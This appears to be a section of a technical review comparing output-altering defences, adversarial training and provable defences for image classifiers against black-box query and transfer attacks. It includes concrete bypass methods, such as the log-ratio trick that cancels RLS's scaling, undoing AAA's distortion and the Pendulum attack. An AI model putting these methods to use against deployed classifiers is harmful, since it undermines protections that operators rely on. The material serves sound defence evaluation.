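Because m is positive, multiplying the logits by it never changes the order of the classes or the label, but it can change the margin widely. If a classifier's logits are 4, 2 and 1, the true margin between the top two probabilities is 0.73, but the attacker sees 0.40 when m = 0.5 and 0.99 when m = 3. An attacker might then find a change to the image that moves the logits to 3.5, 2.3 and 1, which lowers the true margin to 0.51. If m is 0.5 for the old image and 3 for the new one, the margin appears to rise from 0.40 to 0.95, and the attacker rejects a useful change.

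Dashtbani and colleagues compared these defences on a ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet photographs, ε = 0.05 in ℓ∞ and 10,000 queries per image. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Defence | Change in clean accuracy (points) | Square Attack | SignHunter | Bandit | NES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 100 | 99.6 | 99.3 |
| Input noise, ν = 0.02 | −2.1 | 75.5 | 52.2 | 53.3 | 83.8 |
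| Feature noise, σ = 3 | −0.2 | 77.5 | 58.0 | 67.5 | 79.6 |
| Logit noise (Boundary Defense) | −2.2 | 87.8 | 76.5 | 82.3 | 78.4 |
| RLS, m from 0.5 to 10 | 0 | 59.6 | 24.5 | 54.2 | 57.8 |
| RLS, m from 0.5 to 1,000 | 0 | 48.5 | 21.4 | 27.5 | 56.9 |

RLS clearly beats the older random defences here without reducing accuracy, but the benefit depends heavily on the perturbation budget. When Dashtbani and colleagues doubled ε to 0.1, Square Attack succeeded on 87% of the photographs even against the wider range of m. Their figures for the smaller CIFAR-10 images also vary by more than the two or three points that chance would explain. With the same range of m, ε and query budget, Square Attack on a defended ResNet-18 succeeded on 60% of a random sample of 1,000 images and on 69% of the full test set.

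Square Attack's successes against the wider range took only 14 queries on average, so the attack seems either to succeed almost at once or to get stuck. This is probably because it compares each new image's margin with the lowest recorded so far. One draw of a small m can produce a margin so low that later images can hardly beat it. An attacker who knew this could resubmit the current image before each comparison.

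With the wide range, RLS also in effect stops returning scores. About 99% of the time m is above 10, and the classifier then reports a probability close to 1 for its label whatever the image. The calibration figures support this. On CIFAR-10, the wide range raised the calibration error of a ResNet-18 from 2.7% to 4.5%. The network is right on 95.5% of images, so its calibration error would be exactly 4.5% if it always reported a probability of 1. Dashtbani and colleagues measured calibration only on CIFAR-10. A ResNet-50 that is right about three-quarters of the time would have a calibration error of about 25% if it always reported a probability of 1. The narrower range overstates confidence less, but still does so in the 95% of answers where m exceeds 1.

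### What averaging recovers

The standard objection to random defences is that an attacker can submit the same image many times and average the answers. The technique is known as Expectation over Transformation, or EOT. Suppose each returned margin carries independent noise with standard deviation σ. The average of n answers has a standard error of σ/√n, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). To detect a true difference δ at two standard errors, the attacker needs δ ≥ 2σ√(2/n), or

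n ≥ 8σ²/δ²

repeats for each image. With σ = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, that is 800 repeats, and a budget of 10,000 queries pays for only about a dozen comparisons. A step that changes the margin by 0.01, however, needs just 8 repeats. Averaging is thus cheap for attackers who take big steps and expensive for those who take small ones.

An attack can also succeed without being certain of each comparison, which is what the formula measures the queries for. With the same σ and δ, a single unaveraged comparison has the right sign 53% of the time. If helpful and harmful changes are equally common and equally large, spending 800 queries on 400 such comparisons lowers the margin by about 11δ on average, while spending them on one averaged comparison lowers it by about half of δ.

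In Qin and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet, with ν = 0.02 and a fixed budget of 10,000 queries, averaging ten answers raised Square Attack's success rate from 65% to 83%. Square Attack changes large patches of the image, at least early on. NES takes tiny steps, and its success rate fell slightly, from 24% to 22%, because averaging left fewer queries for taking steps. With a budget ten times as large, the rate rose to 31%.

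Their theoretical reply to the objection is that averaging never recovers the true margin, f. The mean of many noisy answers is f_ν(x), the average of f over all the noisy versions of x, which is a blurred copy of f. They prove an upper bound on how far the attacker remains from a point where the slope is zero. The bound shrinks with more repeats, but one term, proportional to ν⁴d³/μ² for an image of d values, stays however many repeats the attacker makes. This is a weak defence of the method because an upper bound only limits how badly the attacker can do, so it cannot show that the attacker does badly. The attacker is also right to lower the blurred margin, because the system under attack is the noisy classifier, which tends to misclassify images whose blurred margin is negative.

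Another reply is to fix the noise for each input. The operator could compute the noise from the image with a secret key, so that the same image always gets the same answer and repeating a query gives the attacker no new information. RND and RLS both draw fresh noise for every query, so their results don't cover this variant. But an attacker can change one pixel by one brightness level, which barely affects the true score but produces new noise, and then average over many such near-copies. If the operator gives near-copies the same noise to prevent this, the noise cancels when the attacker subtracts the scores of two neighbouring images. The noise therefore has to be the same across near-copies but different across the distance of a typical attack step. Such a defence is no longer random in any useful sense, because it replaces the true scores with a fixed, distorted set.

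Averaging repeated answers for the same image weakens RLS, though more slowly than it weakens input noise. Dashtbani and colleagues tested this only on CIFAR-10. With m between 0.5 and 10, Square Attack's success rate on a ResNet-18 rose from 40% without averaging to 55% with 10 answers per image and 74% with 100. The attacks that succeeded with 100 answers took about 2,200 queries on average, well within the usual budget.

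An attacker may also be able to get around RLS without averaging. The log of the ratio between two returned probabilities equals m times the difference between the two original logits, so dividing one such log-ratio by another cancels m. In the example with logits of 4, 2 and 1, the top class leads the second by 2 and the third by 3, and the attacker can recover the ratio 2/3 from a single answer whatever m was. For instance, m = 0.5 gives probabilities of 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14, whose log-ratios are 1.0 and 1.5. The attacker could then lower the margin relative to the spread of the other logits, a quantity that reaches zero at the same decision boundary as the true margin. This attack requires scores for at least three classes with enough decimal places, and it would fail when m is so large that the smaller probabilities round to zero. But Dashtbani and colleagues assume that the classifier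 returns the scaled logits themselves, which would not round to zero. Their adaptive test of RLS used only averaging and did not try the ratio attack.

### Reversing the slope of the margin

The defence in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, known as AAA, uses no randomness. It takes the difference l between the two highest logits, cuts the range of possible differences into intervals of width τ, and reverses the slope inside each one. The midpoint of the interval that contains l is

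l_mid = (floor(l/τ) + 1/2)·τ

and the linear version of AAA aims to return the difference

l_target = l_mid − α·(l − l_mid)

With τ = 6 and α = 1, the paper's settings, a true difference of 5 becomes 1 and a true difference of 1 becomes 5. As the attacker approaches the boundary, the classifier appears to grow more confident, so a greedy search turns back. The returned difference falls as expected only when the true difference crosses from one interval to the next, and then the returned difference drops abruptly by about 12. Altering the scores never changes the sign of the difference, so the label stays the same.

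The operator then looks for new logits that produce the target difference and, at the same time, a well-calibrated top probability. Formally, it minimises

|l(z) − l_target| + β·|p_max(z) − p_cal|

over the logits z, where p_cal is the top probability after temperature scaling and β = 5. The two aims would collide in a two-class problem, where the difference between the logits fixes the probability. With 1,000 classes the operator can adjust the other 998 logits to satisfy both. On a wide ResNet-50, calibration error fell from 5.4% to 4.3%, so customers got slightly better confidence scores than before.

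Chen and colleagues attacked that network on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using 2,500 queries of Square Attack with ε = 4/255 (about 0.016). They report the share of all photographs that the network still classified correctly after the attack. The last column converts this into the share of initially correct classifications that the attack made wrong.

| Defence | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy after the attack (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
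|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 9.3 | 88 |
| RND | 75.3 | 50.5 | 33 |
| Adversarial training | 66.3 | 51.1 | 23 |
| AAA, linear | 77.2 | 62.5 | 19 |
| Adversarial training with AAA | 66.3 | 59.7 | 10 |

AAA is 11 points more accurate under attack than adversarial training, but it was already ahead by nearly that much before the attack. The attack success rates are close, at 19% for AAA and 23% for adversarial training. The more important result is in the last row, where adding AAA to the adversarially trained network raised its accuracy under attack from 51.1% to 59.7% without lowering its clean accuracy. The two methods therefore evidently protect against partly different things.

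Against AAA, accuracy fell to 63.1% in the first 100 queries and only to 62.5% in the next 2,400. Once the early attempts had failed, further searching achieved little, as expected from the theory behind AAA. No defence of this kind can prevent the early successes, because Square Attack starts with stripes and large squares, and if one of those changes the label, the attacker doesn't need to compare scores.

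Chen and colleagues' own adaptive tests were short, using only 100 queries against a 28-layer wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. An attacker who searched for images with a higher returned margin cut the network's accuracy under linear AAA from 81% to 57%. An attacker who knows τ could do better by undoing the distortion. For example, a returned difference of 1 lies in the interval from 0 to 6, so with α = 1 the true difference must be about 5.

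For attackers who know about the defence, the paper offers a smoother version, AAA-sine:

l_target = l − α·τ·sin(π·(1 − 2(l − l_mid)/τ))

With τ = 6 and α = 0.7, the returned difference still rises from 0.3 to 5.7 as the true difference falls from 4.5 to 1.5, but it changes gradually between intervals instead of dropping suddenly. In the same 100-query test, accuracy stayed above 76% against both adaptive attacks.

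A longer test gave a different result. Dashtbani and colleagues designed an attack called Pendulum, which lowers the returned margin as usual until it has made no progress for k steps, then tries to raise it until that stalls too, and keeps alternating. This lets it escape the dips that the sine curve creates. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.05, Pendulum with k = 10 raised Square Attack's success rate against AAA-sine from 46% to 81%. Its successful attacks took about 2,900 queries on average, so a test limited to 100 queries would have missed most of them. *Dashed Line Defense* also reports that adaptive attacks can bypass the leading plug-in defence of this type.

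### Gradient Confusion

Javeri and colleagues think that AAA distorts the wrong thing. AAA reverses the slope of the margin as a function of the logits, but an attacker moves through the space of images. Their Gradient Confusion defence tries to choose scores whose slope in image space points away from the true one. Let f be the gap between the two highest probabilities and f̃ the gap that the attacker sees. The ideal answer ỹ solves

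minimise ⟨∇f(x), ∇f̃(x)⟩ subject to ‖ŷ − ỹ‖₁ ≤ ξ

where ŷ is the network's true probability vector and ξ limits the total change. Solving this exactly is impractical, because the slope of f̃ depends on the very answer that the operator is looking for. The method therefore uses the network's Jacobian J, the table of how strongly each pixel affects each logit. From it the operator calculates the slope that would mislead the attacker most, −JᵀJ∇f, with the gradient now taken with respect to the logits. A numerical solver then searches near ŷ for probabilities whose slope lies as close to this as possible. For ImageNet it adjusts only 20 of the 1,000 probabilities. A last step rescales the result and restores the original top label if it has changed. The extra work adds about 15% to the time for each answer.

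An attacker who knows the method still lacks J, which depends on the network's weights. This is an advantage over AAA, where the attacker can undo the distortion with one known constant. Averaging repeated queries doesn't help either, because each one returns the same distorted scores.

The tests used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, ε = 0.05 for the ℓ∞ attacks and a limit of 1,000 queries. On the transformer ViT-B/16, Gradient Confusion cut Square Attack's success rate from 97.9% to 33.8% and Bandit's from 76.5% to 21.9%. On a ResNet-50, it cut Bandit's rate from 87.1% to 35.7%, and SignHunter succeeded on 20.2% of images. These are large reductions, but the older AAA-sine did as well or better in several of the same tests. On the transformer, Square Attack succeeded on 26.7% of images and SignHunter on 15.1% with AAA-sine, compared with 33.8% and 21.4% with Gradient Confusion. The comparison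 also used the weaker of the two RLS settings in the table above, with m between 0.5 and 10. The two 2026 papers share an author, so they are not fully independent evidence.

The results are better established than the explanation for them. For very small steps, the chance that a comparison has the wrong sign is θ/π, where θ is the angle between the true slope and the one the attacker sees. Javeri and colleagues measured θ during Square Attack. On ten ImageNet photographs, the average for each image ranged from 24° to 84°, with many near 50°, an angle that would make about 28% of comparisons wrong. But any angle below 90° still leads the attacker downhill, and at 50° each step keeps 64% of its effect, so the attack should slow down without stopping. On CIFAR-10, the average angle was about 26° for Gradient Confusion and 9° for AAA, which would make 14% and 5% of comparisons wrong. If the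 angle were the main source of protection, AAA should be far weaker than it is. Square Attack takes large steps, so its behaviour probably depends more on the overall shape of the returned scores than on their slope at one point. Either way, 1,000 queries is a low limit for testing a defence that works by slowing the attacker down.

This protection lowers the quality of the scores customers receive. On ImageNet, the sum of the absolute changes to the probabilities averaged 0.58 for Gradient Confusion, against 0.33 for RLS, 0.28 for AAA and 0.11 for input noise. Since the increases in probability must equal the decreases, 0.58 means that the defence moved 29 percentage points of probability from some classes to others on average. The average is above the limit of ξ = 0.5, presumably because the rescaling and label correction come after the solver. The defence changed the scores for every photograph.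 Javeri and colleagues don't report the calibration error, so the size of the change is the only support for the claim that the confidence scores remain useful.

The paper's adaptive test, on the transformer, built averaging and Pendulum separately into Square Attack. Pendulum was the more successful of the two against Gradient Confusion (30.1% of images) and AAA (40.5%), and averaging was the more successful against RLS (36.2%). By this measure, Gradient Confusion was the strongest defence. The paper doesn't state which norm the test used. If it was the ℓ∞ norm, both adaptive attacks did worse against Gradient Confusion than ordinary Square Attack, which had succeeded on 33.8% of images. If it was the ℓ2 norm, where the ordinary rate was 12.4%, Pendulum more than doubled that rate. Averaging is a poor test of a deterministic defence, because its ten repeated queries all return the same answer.

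### Attackers who ignore the scores

RLS, AAA and Gradient Confusion all preserve the label exactly, so they don't reduce accuracy, but a label-only attack works against them just as well as against an undefended network. Chen and colleagues and Dashtbani and colleagues both acknowledge this, but reply that label-only attacks need far more queries. That is a sound reply for an attacker with a few hundred queries, but it quickly weakens as the number grows. On an undefended ResNet-50, HopSkipJump's median ℓ∞ distance was well below 0.05 after 5,000 queries, so with ε = 0.05 it succeeds on more than half of the images. Square Attack's success rate against the stronger version of RLS was 48.5% after 10,000 queries. At the usual query budget, an attacker facing that defence might do better by ignoring the scores.

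## The case that the model itself must be made robust

AAA, RLS and Gradient Confusion preserve the network's labels, so every image that fooled the network before still fools it, and an attacker can look for such images without querying the network. Supporters of adversarial training conclude that the operator should change the classifier so that fewer of these images exist.

### Adversarial examples from a substitute model

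The substitute in a transfer attack is usually a network whose weights anyone can download, so the attacker can calculate how each pixel affects the network's loss. One common method, MI-FGSM, takes ten steps. At each step the attacker calculates the gradient of the loss, scales it to a standard size, adds it to the sum of the earlier gradients, and moves every colour value up or down by 2/255, depending on the sign of that sum. Summing the gradients evens out the substitute's quirks. The attacker then submits the image to the target. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) sorts transfer attacks into six classes, including attacks that transform the image during the search and attacks that use several substitutes at once.

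Altering the target's scores can't affect an attack that searches without reading them. Defences such as Blacklight, which compare each image with earlier submissions, have the same limitation. Ali, Azad and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* that such defences are not designed to counter attacks that need no queries.

The gap can be large. RobustBlack, a benchmark of black-box attacks on ImageNet (latest version February 2026), includes a transfer attack called LGV. The attacker trains the substitute for five more epochs at a high learning rate, saves 40 sets of weights, and uses them all as substitutes. With ε = 4/255, LGV fooled an undefended ResNet-50 on 90% of images. RobustBlack doesn't cover score-altering defences, but any defence that preserves every label would leave this figure at 90%. At the same ε, Square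 Attack succeeded on only 19% of images against a wider version of the same network defended by AAA.

Output-probability abstention is a partial exception, because a transferred image's wrong label must also reach the probability threshold τ on the target. The attacker can keep perturbing the image until the substitute gives the wrong label a very high probability, but the target may give it a lower one. RobustBlack counts wrong labels whatever their probability, so it doesn't measure how often a high probability transfers along with the label.

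Laboratory tests probably overstate the danger. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) argues that the popular way of testing transfer attacks makes an assumption that violates the black-box setting. According to *Consensus-Robust Transfer Attacks via Parameter and Representation Perturbations*, these attacks often fail when the target's architecture or training differs from the substitute's. *TransferBench* calls earlier tests of attacks that use several substitutes overly optimistic. RobustBlack's substitutes and targets all learned ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A company that trained on private photographs with its own list of classes would probably be safer than the 90% figure suggests, but a company that fine-tuned a public network might not be.

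### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) replaces each image with the worst version of it that an attacker could produce:

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a training image, y its true class, δ the attacker's change and L the loss. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the trainer's. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so the trainer approximates it with a few steps of PGD, the attack that Laidlaw and Feizi adapted to refusing classifiers:

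δ ← clip_ε( δ + α·sign(∇_x L(θ, x + δ, y)) )

where α is the step size and clip_ε brings each value back within ε. The trainer then updates the weights using the loss at x + δ, and repeats this for every batch of images.

A linear classifier with two classes shows what this does. Let m be the log-odds of the true class, which depend on the image through a list of weights w, one for each colour value. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget does best by moving every value by ε in the harmful direction, which lowers m by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The inner problem then has an exact answer, and the trainer minimises

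log(1 + exp(−(m − ε‖w‖₁)))

With 150,528 weights of size 0.001 and ε = 4/255, the attacker can lower the log-odds by 2.4, enough to take a probability of 0.9 below 0.5. The trainer can reduce this drop by making ‖w‖₁ smaller, so that the classifier's confidence changes more slowly as the image changes. In a deep network the effect is similar but less exact. PGD may also miss the worst perturbation δ, and adversarial examples can then survive the training.

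Adversarial training with ten PGD steps takes about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training, because each step needs a forward and backward pass through the network. It also usually lowers accuracy on clean images, by about 11 percentage points in the ImageNet test by Chen, Huang and colleagues.

### RobustBlack's test of 13 attacks

RobustBlack's researchers first compared two ResNet-50s, one ordinary and one adversarially trained, on 5,000 ImageNet images. All the attacks were untargeted, with ε = 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Nine were transfer attacks. The other four used queries:

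- Square Attack, with up to 1,000 queries per image.
- SignFlip, which sees only labels and randomly reverses the signs of parts of the perturbation, also with up to 1,000 queries.
- BASES, which attacks ten substitutes together and uses about 20 queries to decide how much weight to give each one.
- TREMBA, which uses substitutes to learn a small set of promising perturbation patterns, then searches among them with about 4,000 queries.

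Eleven of the 13 attacks succeeded on more than 40% of images on the ordinary network. On the adversarially trained network, the most successful was Square Attack, at 16.1%, down from 79.0%. TREMBA fell from 89.6% to 3.6% and BASES from 81.1% to 2.8%. With four times the computation, these two hybrid attacks succeeded on 5.2% and 2.6% of images.

The researchers then added a fourteenth attack, another transfer method, and tested nine robust networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models. Three had standard adversarial training. Four had adversarial training with heavy data augmentation, regularisation, weight averaging and extensive pretraining. The others were a small vision transformer with extra convolutional layers at the front and an ensemble of one robust and one ordinary network. The table covers seven of the nine. AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks with full access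 to the weights. The last column gives the highest success rate of any transfer or hybrid attack using ordinary substitutes. All figures are percentages, at ε = 4/255.

| Network | Adversarial training | AutoAttack | Square Attack | SignFlip | Best transfer or hybrid attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard | 50.5 | 20.6 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| ResNet-50 | Standard | 43.8 | 16.1 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
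| Wide ResNet-50 | Standard | 42.9 | 15.1 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| ConvNeXt-B | With augmentation and pretraining | 28.0 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Swin-B | With augmentation and pretraining | 27.1 | 8.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| ConvNeXt-L | With augmentation and pretraining | 26.0 | 8.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Swin-L | With augmentation and pretraining | 26.0 | 8.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

Better training clearly helped, but size alone did little. Attackers without access to the weights found Swin-L, a transformer with 197 million parameters, no harder to attack than Swin-B, which has 88 million. The ensemble had the lowest AutoAttack figure, at 25.5%, yet BASES succeeded on it twice as often as on the small ResNet-18 (4.8% against 2.4%). The researchers suspect this is because the ordinary network inside the ensemble resembles the attacker's substitute models.

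An attacker can respond by using robust substitute models. This raised success rates against robust targets by 6.4 percentage points on average. BASES's success rate against Swin-L rose from 1.3% to 12.6%, but its robust substitutes included Swin-B, a smaller network with the same design and kind of training, which gave the attacker an unusual advantage. Against the ordinary ResNet-50, robust substitutes lowered success rates by 35 points on average. An attacker therefore benefits from knowing, or correctly guessing, whether the target is robust.

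The AutoAttack column matters most for the argument about removing adversarial examples. AutoAttack found an adversarial example within 4/255 for 44% of images on the robust ResNet-50, so at least that share still have one. Square Attack, with 1,000 queries, found one for 16%. The model is really robust on most of the images where Square Attack failed, but more than a quarter of all images were safe only because the search missed an adversarial example that exists. Supporters of adversarial training criticise output defences for this kind of protection. In Chen and colleagues' test, Square Attack beat an adversarially trained wide ResNet-50 on 23% of images with 2,500 queries at the same ε, so the usual limit of 10,000 queries would probably bring the 16% closer to AutoAttack's 44%.

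### What happens with a larger perturbation budget

RobustBlack reports that with ε raised to 16/255 and the query budget doubled, the gap between the two ResNet-50s narrowed and Square Attack's success rate reached 79%. The low success rates show that adversarial training removed many adversarial examples that differ from the original image by at most four brightness levels out of 255, but they don't carry over to a range four times as wide.

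The 79% figure may be a copying error, because RobustBlack also reports 79.04% as Square Attack's success rate against the undefended network, before adversarial training cut it to 16.06%. The paper also describes TREMBA, at 32.7%, as the only attack to exceed 30% at very large perturbation budgets, which would be wrong if Square Attack had reached 79% on the robust network. A figure of about that size is still plausible, because in independent experiments by Qin and colleagues, Square Attack succeeded on 84% of images against an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with ε = 0.05 (about 13/255) and up to 10,000 queries.

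That result also changes the comparison with output defences. With the same ε and query limit, Square Attack succeeded on 48.5% to 59.6% of images against an ordinary ResNet-50 protected by RLS. Although adversarial training looks strong at 4/255, output defences look stronger than it does at 13/255, at least against an attacker who makes no special effort to get around them. Comparing RobustBlack's 16% directly with RLS's 48.5% would be misleading, because the attack on RLS had three times the perturbation budget and ten times the queries.

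The protection against transfer attacks weakened less. LGV's success rate against the robust ResNet-50 rose from 1.3% at 4/255 to 15.2% at 16/255, while on the ordinary network it rose from 90.1% to 99.7%. Even with the larger budget, adversarial training protected well against attacks made using substitutes that had only ordinary training.

### The reply from supporters of output defences

An operator can add an output defence in an afternoon, even to a network bought from someone else, whereas adversarial training requires retraining the network. In Chen and colleagues' test, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by 42 points but lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 11 points, which increased mistakes on those images by nearly half. At these rates, it increases the total number of correct answers only if more than a fifth of the images are finished adversarial examples. If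 one mistake caused by an attacker does as much harm as a hundred ordinary ones, the break-even share falls to about 0.3%. Whether adversarial training is worthwhile therefore depends mostly on what the classifier is for.

Robust training may also be reducing accuracy on clean images less than it used to. If RobustBlack's attack success rates count only images that the network first classified correctly, its figures for Swin-L imply a clean accuracy of about 80%. However, the same network might have been more accurate with ordinary training, and few operators can afford to train one this large.

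Supporters of output defences also point out that an operator can combine them with adversarial training. AAA lowered Square Attack's success rate on an adversarially trained network from 23% to 10%. *Combating Adversaries with Anti-adversaries* (Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar gain from a defence that changes the image instead of the scores. An added layer finds the network's label for the image, then uses two gradient steps to alter the image so that the network becomes more confident in that label. The network then classifies the altered image. On four adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, the layer cut Square Attack's success rate from 26–38% to 11–16%.

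To test convincingly whether the methods add to each other, researchers would need four versions of one network: ordinary, robust, ordinary with the output defence, and robust with the output defence. They would use the same images, ε and query budget for all four, and judge each version by the strongest attack they could design against it. The output defence adds something if the fourth version does better than both the second and the third. Chen and colleagues ran all four versions on ImageNet, but against a fixed Square Attack. The attack's success rate on the combined version was 10%, compared with the roughly 5% expected if the two defences worked independently, so they seem to protect many of the same images. Alfarra and colleagues report improvements even under attacks designed around their layer, with the original network's robustness as a lower bound. Against transferred images,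 a combination can't be stronger than the robust network alone if the added defence keeps every label.

### What this view predicts for abstention

Refusing low-confidence images should help a robust network more than an ordinary one. The earlier refusal-band example showed that refusals add little to the change an attacker must make when confidence changes steeply, and adversarial training makes confidence change more slowly. Suppose an ordinary network starts with log-odds of 10 for the correct label, and the attacker can lower them by 10 for each brightness level of change. The label flips after 1 level, and refusing images below 0.9 confidence adds only 0.2 levels. If a robust network starts at log-odds of 3 and loses 0.6 per level, its label flips after 5 levels, and the same threshold adds 3.7. An attacker allowed 6 levels could then fool the ordinary network with or without refusals,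 but could fool the robust network only if that network never refused images.

This is a prediction, and no published experiment appears to have tested it by comparing the effect of a refusal threshold on robust and ordinary ImageNet networks under query attack. Al Makdah and colleagues' handwritten-digit classifiers support the mechanism, since the smoother ones had wider refusal regions. One weakness of the prediction is that a robust network is probably less confident about clean images too, so a threshold of 0.9 would reject more ordinary customers. If the operator lowered it to 0.7 to keep them, the extra distance in the example would shrink from 3.7 levels to 1.4.

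## The case that only a proof is enough

The attack success rates that support output defences and adversarial training all come from particular attacks, and a better attack can raise them. The Pendulum attack raised the success rate against AAA-sine, and such reversals are common. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) recalls that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner studied ten proposed methods of detecting adversarial examples and bypassed all ten. Some researchers conclude that a defence should come with a proof that bounds what an attacker can achieve with q queries, using any method.

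Such a proof needs something that the attacker doesn't know or can't control. If a fixed classifier has an adversarial example for some image, one possible attack happens to submit that example first and succeeds with a single query, and no bound can exclude that attack. A bound becomes possible when the operator could have built many different classifiers and the attacker can't tell in advance which one is in use.

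The proof may still rest on assumptions. Cryptographers usually show that breaking a complicated system would require breaking a simpler one, and then let everyone try to break the simpler one. A defence with this kind of proof can fail, but researchers know which assumption to test. However, *Query complexity of adversarial attacks* acknowledges that provable defences are often impractical or protect only against very small perturbations.

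### Secret codewords

*A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning* applies the cryptographers' method to a classifier that can refuse. The operator trains M networks, each to separate two groups of classes. For each network, the operator assigns every class to group +1 or group −1 by coin toss. One network might have to tell cats, ships and frogs from everything else, and another cats and trucks from everything else. A class's codeword is the list of its groups across the M networks, and the operator keeps all the codewords secret.

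When a customer submits an image, each network returns a group, so together they produce a string of M bits. The classifier finds the codeword that differs from this string in the fewest places. If the two differ in fewer than Mr places, where r is a threshold set by the operator, it returns that codeword's class. Otherwise it refuses. The attacker sees only the class or the refusal.

With ten classes, M = 20 and r = 0.1, Mr is 2, so the classifier accepts at most one wrong bit. Two random codewords differ in about 10 of the 20 places. To get a cat classified as a dog, the attacker has to flip at least eight of those ten bits and leave nearly all the others unchanged. The classifier accepts about 210 of the 1,048,576 possible strings (each codeword and its 20 nearest neighbours) and rejects the rest.

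Refusing also hides the individual networks. The 20th network affects the answer only if the other 19 bits differ from some codeword in exactly one place. If they match a codeword completely, the classifier answers regardless of the 20th bit. If they differ from every codeword in two or more places, it refuses regardless. Each codeword has 19 strings at distance one, so with ten classes the 20th bit matters for 190 of the 524,288 possible strings, or about one in 2,800. A classifier that always answered would have many more such strings, because a single bit would decide the answer for any string about equally far from its two nearest codewords.

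The paper's Lemma A.1 gives a general upper limit on the probability that one network affects the answer to a query:

4N · √((1 − r)/(2πMr)) · 2^(−M(1 − H(r)))

Here N is the number of classes and H(r) = −r·log₂ r − (1 − r)·log₂(1 − r), which is 0.469 for r = 0.1. The lemma overcounts critical strings, so for N = 10 and M = 20 the limit is about 0.007 instead of one in 2,800. The limits add up over a series of queries, so after about 150 queries the total reaches 1 and guarantees nothing. With M = 50, the limit per query falls to about 7·10⁻⁸, and the total after 10,000 queries is only 0.0007.

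These figures are for one hidden network. The proof has to cover all M networks at once, so its last step multiplies the limit by M, but the paper's theorem omits this factor. The corrected limit reaches 100% after about seven queries with M = 20, and is about 3% after 10,000 queries with M = 50.

If the answers reveal nothing about any single network, the attacker has to choose a perturbation as if the coin tosses were still to come. Suppose that, when a network puts the true class and the target class in different groups, any such perturbation fails to change its answer with probability at least δ. The two codewords differ in about half of their places, so about δM/2 bits will be wrong for the target class, and the classifier refuses unless fewer than Mr are wrong. When δ/2 is larger than r, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about sums of random events, limits the attacker's chance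 of success to

exp(−2M(δ/2 − r)²)

With r = 0.1 and δ = 0.4, this is 0.37 for M = 50 and 0.00005 for M = 500. An attacker who will accept any of the nine wrong classes has up to nine chances. The proof includes this factor of nine at first but later drops it. With the factor included, the limit on the attacker's chance is above 1 for 50 networks, which guarantees nothing, and about 0.0004 for 500. Fifty networks may therefore be enough to hide the components but not to stop the attack.

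### Where the codeword proof stops

The proof covers only an attacker who chooses every query before seeing any answer. According to the paper, the proof doesn't extend to a second round of queries that depends on the first, and it leaves out attacks that make tens of thousands of adaptive queries. Square Attack and HopSkipJump both use earlier answers to choose later queries, so the proof doesn't cover them.

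This gap would be hard to close. Lemma A.1 applies to a query that the attacker chooses without any knowledge of the codewords, but an attacker who bisects between an answered image and a refused one ends up where a small change in the bits, perhaps in a single one, decides the answer. One could try adding up the limits for every query that any sequence of answers might lead to. But each query has 11 possible answers (ten classes and a refusal), so even with M = 50 and a single hidden network, the total passes 1 at the eighth query.

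The lemma also assumes that all strings are equally likely, which is doubtful for real images. An ordinary photograph of a cat produces a string close to the cat codeword. If each network has a 5% chance of getting its bit wrong, independently of the others, exactly one of the first 19 bits is wrong 38% of the time. Whether the classifier answers then depends on the 20th network, so the lemma's limit of 0.007 is far too low for such an image.

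The assumption about δ has no proof either, but the researchers tested it on CIFAR-10. They trained 40 random two-group networks and attacked them with images made on an ordinary ten-class network, changing each colour value by at most 8 brightness levels. The assumption held for most pairs of classes but not for "frog", because the attack could push many images towards that class on nearly all the networks. The researchers suspect that each network learns to recognise frogs separately, whichever group frogs are in.

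Ten classes can be split into two groups in only 511 ways, so an attacker could train a network for each split and look for a perturbation that works on nearly all of them. With 1,000 classes this would be impossible. The researchers expect security to improve as the number of classes grows, although the operator would need more networks.

They also attacked the complete system on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using a substitute model trained over ten rounds of queries, and report good resistance at low values of r. But the attack was weak. The substitute had only two layers, and the attacker took a single gradient step and queried a version of the classifier that never refused.

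An operator can't easily combine this defence with adversarial training. The threshold r must be above the networks' ordinary error rate, or the classifier will refuse too many clean images, but it must be below δ/2 for the guarantee to hold. Adversarial training usually raises the ordinary error rate, and therefore r, so the researchers consider the two methods incompatible.

### How many classifiers training could produce

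In *Query complexity of adversarial attacks*, the secret is the training images and any random choices made in training. The attacker knows the learning method and the distribution of images and labels, has unlimited computing power, and may choose each query after seeing the earlier answers. The classifier has two classes and returns only a label. After the last query, the attacker must commit to a perturbation rule, which assigns every possible image a change within the budget.

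The query complexity of a learning method is the smallest number of queries that lets some attacker fool the classifier on at least half as many images as an attacker who knows the classifier completely. The attacker has to manage this for 99% of training sets.

The main theorem has a short proof. Consider all the classifiers that training could produce, weighted by how likely each one is. Let s be the largest share of them on which any single perturbation rule succeeds. An attacker with q yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2^q cases, so the attack can end in at most 2^q different rules. Each rule works on at most a share s of the classifiers, and together the rules cover at most 2^q·s. To succeed with probability 1 − κ, the attacker therefore needs

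q ≥ log₂((1 − κ)/s)

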